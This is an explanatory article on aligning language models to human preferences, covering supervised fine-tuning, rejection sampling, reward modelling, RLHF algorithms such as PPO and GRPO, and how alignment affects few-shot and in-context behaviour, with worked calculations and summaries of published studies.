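# Aligning foundation models to human preferences: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and their effects on few-shot behaviour

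## What is preference alignment, and what is few-shot behaviour?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. Preference alignment is further training, after pretraining, that makes the model's answers more like the ones people want. Few-shot behaviour is what a model does when its input includes a handful of worked examples and it receives no further training. Preference alignment can change how well a model performs with such examples.

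### A likely continuation and a wanted answer

A pretrained model, or base model, continues text. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, is a well-known example. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) shows GPT-3 responding to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with a string of similar requests, including "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since on a web page the prompt could easily be part of a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback, gives an explanation that begins "People went to the moon".

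Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace the problem to the training objective. Predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions, and making a model bigger does not necessarily make it better at following them. Their training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and the researchers themselves, and they do not equate these preferences with "human values".

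Some vocabulary makes the change easier to describe. The text that goes in is the prompt, x, and the text that comes out is the response, y. A language model gives every possible response a probability, and a program then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Seen this way the model is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The notation is π(y|x). Because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the probability of a whole response is a product:

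π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Fine-tuning further trains the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities. GPT-3 could already produce the explanation of the moon landing, and fine-tuning made it likely to do so.

Responses used in fine-tuning are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, at or near its current state, and off-policy if they come from people, other models or a much earlier state of the same model. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that usage varies. In reinforcement learning proper, "on-policy" means that the data for an update come from the most recent version of the policy, but people who collect preference data apply the term to anything from the current family of models.

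The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

which amounts to drawing responses from P and averaging the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. Then:

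- KL(base‖tuned) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614
- KL(tuned‖base) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

In the first line, half the draws are B, which the tuned model almost never gives, and each of those draws contributes ln 50 to the average. In the second line, the draws come from the tuned model and are almost never B. If B's probability under the tuned model falls to zero, the first figure becomes infinite, while the second rises only to ln 2, about 0.69. The standard reinforcement learning objective penalises the second quantity, KL(tuned‖base), so the tuned model can completely lose an answer that the base model gave half the time and still incur only a finite penalty. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. In Lambert's convention, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *What Is Lost in Post-Training*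 (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for the inverse, so a larger β there lets the policy move further away.

### Signals of preference

Training a model towards what people want requires a record of their preferences. The most direct record is a demonstration, which is a good answer written by a person that training makes the model more likely to produce. A demonstration specifies tone, length, layout and content all at once. It doesn't show which answers to avoid or how much worse a slightly different answer would have been, and its quality depends on the writer's ability.

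In a pairwise comparison, the labeller reads two responses and picks one. Lambert argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But *Let Me Teach You* (2023), which applies research on teaching to model feedback, observes that "A is better than B" gives little information about how good either response is or how to improve it. A labeller may prefer A even when both responses are wrong. Some labelling schemes also record the strength of the preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B, but reduced those judgements to a plain choice between the two for training.

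A rating, say from 1 to 5, records how good a response is in absolute terms, which a comparison does not. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes ratings as significantly more expressive than comparisons, but prone to poor calibration and to inconsistency between labellers, who may give the same response different scores. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), close calls are also difficult to rate because the labeller scores each response on its own. Developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary data. Free-form comments would convey more than either, since they can explain what is wrong and how to fix it, but they are hard to turn into a number that training can maximise, and developers have explored them less.

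People can write general principles instead of judging responses themselves, and have a second language model, the judge, apply the principles to particular responses. In Constitutional AI, the best-known example, developed by Anthropic, the judge receives a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written list, and selects the better response. A rubric is a more recent form of written guidance, a checklist for one particular prompt. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Principles can state general rules that examples would leave implicit, but they miss whatever nobody thought to write down, and the judge's own errors enter the data. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more AI labels doesn't correct their bias, because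 averaging reduces only the noise.

Automatic checks don't need a judge. A program can compare a final number with the known solution, run code against tests, or verify a formal constraint. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A program can verify that constraint, but not whether the poem is good. Much of the research that compares training methods relies on tasks with checkable answers, where "what people want" means only "the correct answer", so the results may not carry over to matters of taste or judgement.

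### Learning from examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning changes the weights. In-context learning leaves them alone and changes only the prompt. Here is a prompt with three labelled examples and a fourth case to complete:

```
Review: The plot never gets going.          Sentiment: negative
Review: I laughed from start to finish.     Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.    Sentiment: negative
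Review: The ending made up for everything.  Sentiment:
```

A base model continues this like any other text, and the likely continuation is "positive". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the vocabulary still in use. In the few-shot condition, the prompt contains several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. One-shot means a single demonstration, and zero-shot means an instruction alone. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with the same weights throughout. "Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

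The second reading seems right for TriviaQA, since a few dozen trivia questions do not contain the answer to the next one. The examples must be bringing out knowledge that the model already has. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of examples capability elicitation. The sentiment prompt is another case, because a capable model can already tell praise from complaint, and the examples establish only that this is the task and that the answer is one word. Base models often need that sort of help. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name but then continues with dates, executive orders and scraps of web pages.

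In the same format, the labels could instead record the taste of one contrarian viewer, who enjoys whatever reviewers complain about. The first and third examples then become "positive", the second becomes "negative", and the right completion for the fourth is "negative". The model can't get this answer from general knowledge of films or language. It has to use the examples to override its default reading, an ability that Sorensen and colleagues call in-context steerability. In their Bayesian description, the model should consider many possible rules and update their probabilities as it sees each example.

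A small calculation shows why the strength of the default matters. An ideal Bayesian reader might start with a 1% belief in the reversed rule and a 99% belief in the ordinary one. If each reversed label has a probability of 0.95 under the reversed rule and 0.05 under the ordinary one, every example multiplies the odds in favour of reversal by 19. Three examples multiply them by 6,859, which raises the reader's belief in the reversal to about 98.6%. If the initial belief is one in a million, the same three examples raise it to only 0.7%. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian readers, but the arithmetic suggests how training that strengthens a default could make contrary examples ineffective even though the model can still tell praise from complaint.

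Instructions, like examples, can steer a model. Dierking and colleagues define steerability as the ability to enact a perspective faithfully on explicit instruction, and distinguish it from default behaviour, which is what the model does when the prompt specifies no perspective. They write that an assistant might suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should switch once it is clear the user is vegan. Neither property implies the other. A model can lean heavily to one side by default and still be fully steerable, so a lopsided default is not in itself evidence that the model has lost steerability.

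"Elicitation" can also refer to an effect of training that doesn't involve examples in a prompt. Under the distinction in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), post-training (everything after pretraining) elicits a capability if it makes already accessible behaviour more likely, and creates one if it extends what the model can reach.

Elicitation by example is now largely obsolete. In 2020, GPT-3 users often needed demonstrations to get a task done reliably. A year later, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, a procedure they named instruction tuning. They tested the model, FLAN, on types of task they had held out of its training. Without examples, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and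 few-shot GPT-3 on 10. In 2022, InstructGPT added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and labellers preferred its answers even to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. ChatGPT brought the same approach to the general public at the end of that year, and users could now get many tasks done just by asking. Examples remain useful for steering, because training in advance cannot supply the facts about a particular user or an unfamiliar dataset.

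### Four meanings of robustness

Claims that one training method is more "robust" than another can refer to at least four properties:

- Good answers on unfamiliar inputs, also known as out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used in training. InstructGPT could answer questions about code, and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either.
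- Retention of earlier abilities. Severe failure here is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an old skill.
- Response to examples that contradict the default, as with the contrarian viewer.
- Stability when the wording or order of a prompt changes. Lambert reports that formatting alone can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Dierking and colleagues guard against one such effect by presenting every pair of answer options in both orders and averaging the results.

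A method can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. The training that let InstructGPT handle rare kinds of instruction also lowered its scores, relative to GPT-3, on several older benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they could greatly reduce it by mixing pretraining text into the updates. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models kept their ability to use examples for elicitation but often lost some steerability. The last two properties on the list can also conflict. A model that ignored the examples in its prompt would be perfectly stable, because it would give the same answer whatever order they came in, but it would get the contrarian viewer wrong every time.

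## How does supervised fine-tuning align a model?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. SFT changes the training data but keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token.

### The loss, token by token

For a prompt x and a demonstrated response y of T tokens, the SFT loss is the average negative log probability of the demonstrated tokens:

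L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is (0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105)/3 ≈ 0.340. Training adjusts the weights to raise these probabilities, and the loss would reach zero only if the model gave every token a probability of 1. For a whole dataset, the usual formula averages over all response tokens, so a 500-token response counts ten times as much as a 50-token one.

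The model reads the prompt, but the loss excludes the prompt's tokens, which practitioners call masking. Lambert explains that the model should learn to answer users' queries, not to predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. In a conversation with several turns, developers compute the loss on either every assistant reply or only the last one.

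This convention may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and fine-tuned five base models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, the conventional setting was not the best of the 35 tested in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because choosing the best of 35 settings after seeing the benchmark scores would yield some gain even if the weights made no difference. In nine of the pairings, the gain was under 5%. Scoring prompt and response equally, as *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes, was best in only one pairing. According to Chatterjee and colleagues,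 equal scoring helps mainly when prompts are long and responses short, or when there are few training examples. In those cases the responses alone give the model little to learn from.

### Matching the demonstrators

Different people answer the same prompt differently. Write p(y|x) for the share of demonstrators who would give response y. Leaving aside the division by length, the expected loss is

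−Σ p(y|x) ln π(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) + KL(p‖π)

The first term on the right measures the demonstrators' variability, which training can't change. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising KL(p‖π), the forward KL, in which the demonstrators' distribution p comes first.

Suppose a user asks for a name for a black cat, and 70% of demonstrators give "Midnight" as their whole response while 30% give "Olive". If the model suggests "Midnight" with probability q and "Olive" otherwise, the expected loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

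| q | Expected loss | KL(p‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7. It becomes infinite as Olive's probability goes to zero, so SFT strongly penalises always giving the majority answer. SFT therefore tends to preserve variety in the data, including mistakes. If Olive were a common factual error instead of a reasonable name for a cat, the optimum would still be to produce it 30% of the time.

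### What imitation leaves out

Demonstrations don't show a model which answers to avoid, and the loss doesn't supply that information. Raising one token's probability lowers the others, because they must all sum to one. But the loss pushes down each alternative's score (the number from which the network computes the probability) in proportion to the probability it already had, regardless of its quality. Suppose the demonstration reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and, after "is", the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "the", which might have led to "the city of Canberra". One SFT step pushes both scores down equally hard, although only "Sydney" is wrong. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which compares whole responses and also trains the model on which kinds to avoid.

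A second gap, which researchers call exposure bias, is between the text the model trains on and the text it has to continue. During SFT, the model predicts the fiftieth token of a response from 49 tokens that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it predicts that token from 49 of its own. If a model has a 1% chance at each token of departing from the kind of text in the demonstrations, it has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of going 200 tokens without doing so. Most departures don't matter, and pretraining has prepared the model to continue many kinds of text. An early mistake in a calculation is more serious, because the demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from it. SFT can also weaken abilities the model already had or generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks, though the severity of these problems is best judged by comparison with reinforcement learning.

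### Keeping only the best samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning closes part of this gap by letting the model write its own training data. The recipe, as Lambert gives it, has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30 or more, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score each one with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give every response a number for how good it is.
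3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or the highest-scoring responses overall.
4. Run ordinary SFT on what remains.

The two selection rules can give quite different datasets. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, the five highest-scoring responses overall include two to one prompt and none to another, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting the highest scores overall therefore favours prompts the model already handles well.

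Sampling more responses helps because good ones may be rare. If one response in ten is good, a batch of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one. The reward model must still score it highly enough for it to be selected. Lambert recommends training on randomly chosen responses from the same samples as a control. If training on the selected responses works no better, the reward model is not helping.

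The last step is plain SFT, but a preference signal has already determined which responses the model will imitate. In the cat example, a model that matches the demonstrators draws ten names, and the reward model scores Midnight very slightly higher than Olive. Olive gets into the training set only if all ten draws are Olive, which happens about six times in a million. SFT then trains the model to match a distribution that is almost entirely Midnight. The result is much closer to maximising a reward than to copying people, even though the loss is the same and the rejected responses never enter it. Any comparison of "SFT" with reinforcement learning therefore depends on where the SFT responses came from.

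### How little is enough?

Several results in 2023 suggested that the model learned hardly anything new from the demonstrations. In the best known, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta on just 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and wrote or adapted the other 250, aiming for varied prompts and a uniform style of response.

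Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These competitors had all received far more post-training than LIMA.

Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model supported this. Filtering the data for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the answers by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not improve it. Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people, a view they called the Superficial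 Alignment Hypothesis. They acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample could often lead to a weak response.

If alignment is mostly format, a prompt might be able to supply it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked at what tuning changes. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with the chat version of Llama-2-7B and checked how the base model would have ranked each token in those answers. The token was the base model's top-ranked option 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed less as the answer went on.

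These percentages are easy to overinterpret. The base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, so it had a good opening to work from at every step. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them can determine whether the model answers or refuses.

Lin and colleagues then tested a method they named URIAL, which puts a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens before every question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contained general instructions and three examples in a polished assistant style. Language-model judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its officially tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF, but the weaker Llama-2-7B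 scored 4.33, below its tuned version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues noted that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

### Does prompting really match tuning?

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10.

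| Model | Turn 1, prompted base | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 2, prompted base | Turn 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting outscored tuning only on the first turn, and only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored far lower with the newer Llama-3 models and GPT-4. Some of the second-turn deficit arises because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. Rewriting its examples as two-turn conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the tuned version scored 7.73.

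URIAL's success was also partly independent of its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

The tuned models in the table were trained on large datasets and often with RLHF, so they don't isolate the effect of SFT. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same examples for prompting and SFT. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods performed almost equally well on the first turn up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving and prompting did not. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. SFT was better on second turns for both models, even though every example had only one turn. Prompting can therefore substitute for SFT when there are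 only a handful of examples and a single question, but it makes much poorer use of a large dataset.

Two more recent tests gave base and tuned models the same examples. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) had them sort bank customers' queries. The base Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance with one to five examples and improved as the number rose from 50 to 70 per category, but its tuned version stayed well ahead. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also beat their base versions at detecting illicit promotions when given 32 examples. Each result comes from one classification task, so neither can settle the question for open-ended requests.

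### Is alignment superficial?

A further objection is that LIMA's judges may have been rewarding presentation rather than correctness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-trained one 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time. It favoured fluent, well-laid-out answers over correct ones, which is a serious problem for evidence that rests on overall preference.

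Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type and found that formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly attributes a large part of alignment to superficial changes, but not reasoning or the integration of context. Lambert thinks LIMA got important intuitions right "for the wrong reasons". A few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's chat scores without teaching it harder skills, and he estimates that an excellent general model needs around a million prompts.

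Much of this dispute depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measurable definition. They ask how long a program must be, in bits, to bring a given model to a given score on a task. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or small set of extra weights it contains, but not the model itself. Nobody can compute the shortest such program, so any program that works gives only an upper limit on the minimum length.

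A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the GSM8K score of the base version of Olmo3-32B, an open model, from below 30% to 72.2%. Prompts with examples were generally the best option at the shortest lengths, and training became worthwhile when longer programs were allowed. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score as a base model. After post-training, it gained little from programs longer than roughly one kilobyte, though the post-training data had included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the drop in the length needed.

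Under this definition, the hypothesis still holds in a weaker form, which is that a short program can bring a pretrained model to a good score on many tasks. This is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that the best scores take much more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in the definition for this reason.

### Which demonstrations work best?

LIMA advised choosing a few examples with great care. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested data selection on a much larger scale in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using ten English datasets that covered general chat, code, mathematics and older language tasks, and measured the change in performance on 12 benchmarks.

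With 1,000 examples from each source, the general-purpose Alpaca and UltraChat sets gave more consistent gains than the LIMA data, and FLAN's instruction-tuning data lowered scores on most tasks. As Zhou and colleagues had found, the number of examples mattered little. For the three base models on which dataset sizes were compared, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000.

The training data's perplexity under the base model was the best predictor of improvement. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the three-token response above, with a loss of 0.340, has a perplexity of about 1.4. Lower perplexity means the model already assigns the text a higher probability. Datasets with low perplexity tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted these gains better than the similarity of topic between the training data and the benchmark. Topic still had some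 effect, since mathematics data helped most with mathematics. The evidence is a correlation across only ten datasets, which also differ in other ways, and Harada and colleagues caution that perplexity depends partly on how each model splits text into tokens.

If the pattern holds, SFT works best when the training answers are close to those the model would already give. Rejection sampling produces such data automatically, because the model writes every response.

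## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to increase its reward without moving too far from the starting model. The starting model has usually had some supervised fine-tuning, so that its responses are worth comparing. RLHF trains directly on the reward model's scores, so it can make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely, whereas rejection sampling uses the scores only to choose which responses the model will imitate.

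### From comparisons to a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and swap its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, for one that outputs a single number, r(x,y). They train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

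Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the labeller picks A, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The loss for one comparison is the negative log probability of the labeller's choice:

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If A scores one point higher than B and the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.313. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.313, and training changes the scores more.

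When labellers split 73 to 27 on a pair of responses, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 1. The reward gap therefore measures how consistently labellers prefer one response, not how much better it is. A small improvement that every labeller notices gets a larger gap than a big one that only two-thirds of them appreciate.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which is efficient because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a test of generalisation, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 70% accurate for other labellers.

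### Reward minus a penalty for distance

The next step is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the expectation E is over responses drawn from π, and π₀ is the starting policy. This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

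β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives this proof, but its β is the inverse of the coefficient used here.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives the second row of the table.

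| β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

For any two responses, the solution multiplies the starting odds by e^(reward gap/β). A gap of 1 multiplies them by 1.28 when β is 4 and by 55 when β is 0.25, so a small β can put nearly all the probability on one response, making the policy's answers less varied. Two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio, and a response that the starting policy could never give stays impossible. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. For InstructGPT, human ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

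### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Developers can't apply the formula for π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. They sample responses instead and adjust the weights a little at a time. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Since ∇ ln π = ∇π/π, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇ Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇ ln π(y|x)

The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over the model's own responses, so a batch of samples can estimate it. Training draws a response, scores it, and raises its log probability in proportion to the score. SFT takes the same kind of step, but uses a demonstrator's response and always gives it a weight of 1. A common way to include the KL penalty is to subtract β ln(π/π₀) from the reward.

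Raw scores make the gradient estimates very noisy. If two responses score 100 and 101, training pushes strongly toward both, and which one gains probability depends largely on which the model happened to sample more often. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 turns the scores into −0.5 and +0.5. The expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities must still sum to one, but the estimate varies much less. A reward minus its baseline is called an advantage.

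Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns its baseline. A second network, the value model, predicts the eventual reward at each token, so different tokens in one response can have different advantages. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

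min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when sampled. If its advantage is positive, training raises the probability until it reaches 0.12, after which this token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the cut-off is 0.08. When other updates have moved the probability the wrong way, say down to 0.07 for a token with a positive advantage, the gradient remains and pushes it back up. The comparison here is with the policy that produced the current batch, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of training.

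Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, does not use the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 3, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training makes the tokens in the first response more likely and those in the last two less likely, while the second response contributes nothing. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would have no effect. GRPO then applies PPO's clipping, and its standard form puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting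 it from the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each correct answer when half the group succeeds. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, which reduces these advantages to 0.94 and 0.5. Lambert sees a trade-off in this, because hard prompts with one success in many attempts may be the most useful to learn from.

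Clipping also limits how much the probability of a rare token can rise in each batch, even when that token begins a crucial step of reasoning. A token with a probability of 0.001, for example, reaches its limit at 0.0012. Newer algorithms change how clipping works. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO limits the weight on each token's gradient without cutting it to zero.

### Best-of-N sampling and automatic checks

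Best-of-N sampling is rejection sampling without the final training step. The user sees whichever of N responses the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights stay the same, but the policy has to generate N responses for every request.

With N = 4 and the three responses from the table above, best-of-N selects response 3 if any of the four draws produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. It selects response 1 only if all four draws produce it, with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, and response 2 with the remaining probability of 0.53. The probability of response 3 matches its value at β = 1, but the other two differ because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. If response 3 had a reward of 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would give the same probabilities, while the KL-regularised optimum would put almost all its probability on response 3.

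For mathematics or code, a program can supply the reward, typically 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The optimal policy π* then multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, a model that is right 10% of the time would be right 45% of the time at the optimum, and the correct answers would keep their probabilities relative to one another. Lambert reports that the KL penalty has become less common with automatic checks, and that many developers of reasoning models switch it off. Without the penalty, any policy that always passes the check is optimal, however far it is from the starting model.

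Checking only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process reward models are meant to fix this by scoring each step of a solution, but they need labels for individual steps and bring back a learned reward model, which can be wrong.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for much of the work that followed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings of model outputs for 33,000, and ran PPO on 31,000 more that needed no human labels. They trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters this way. At the largest size, SFT and reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

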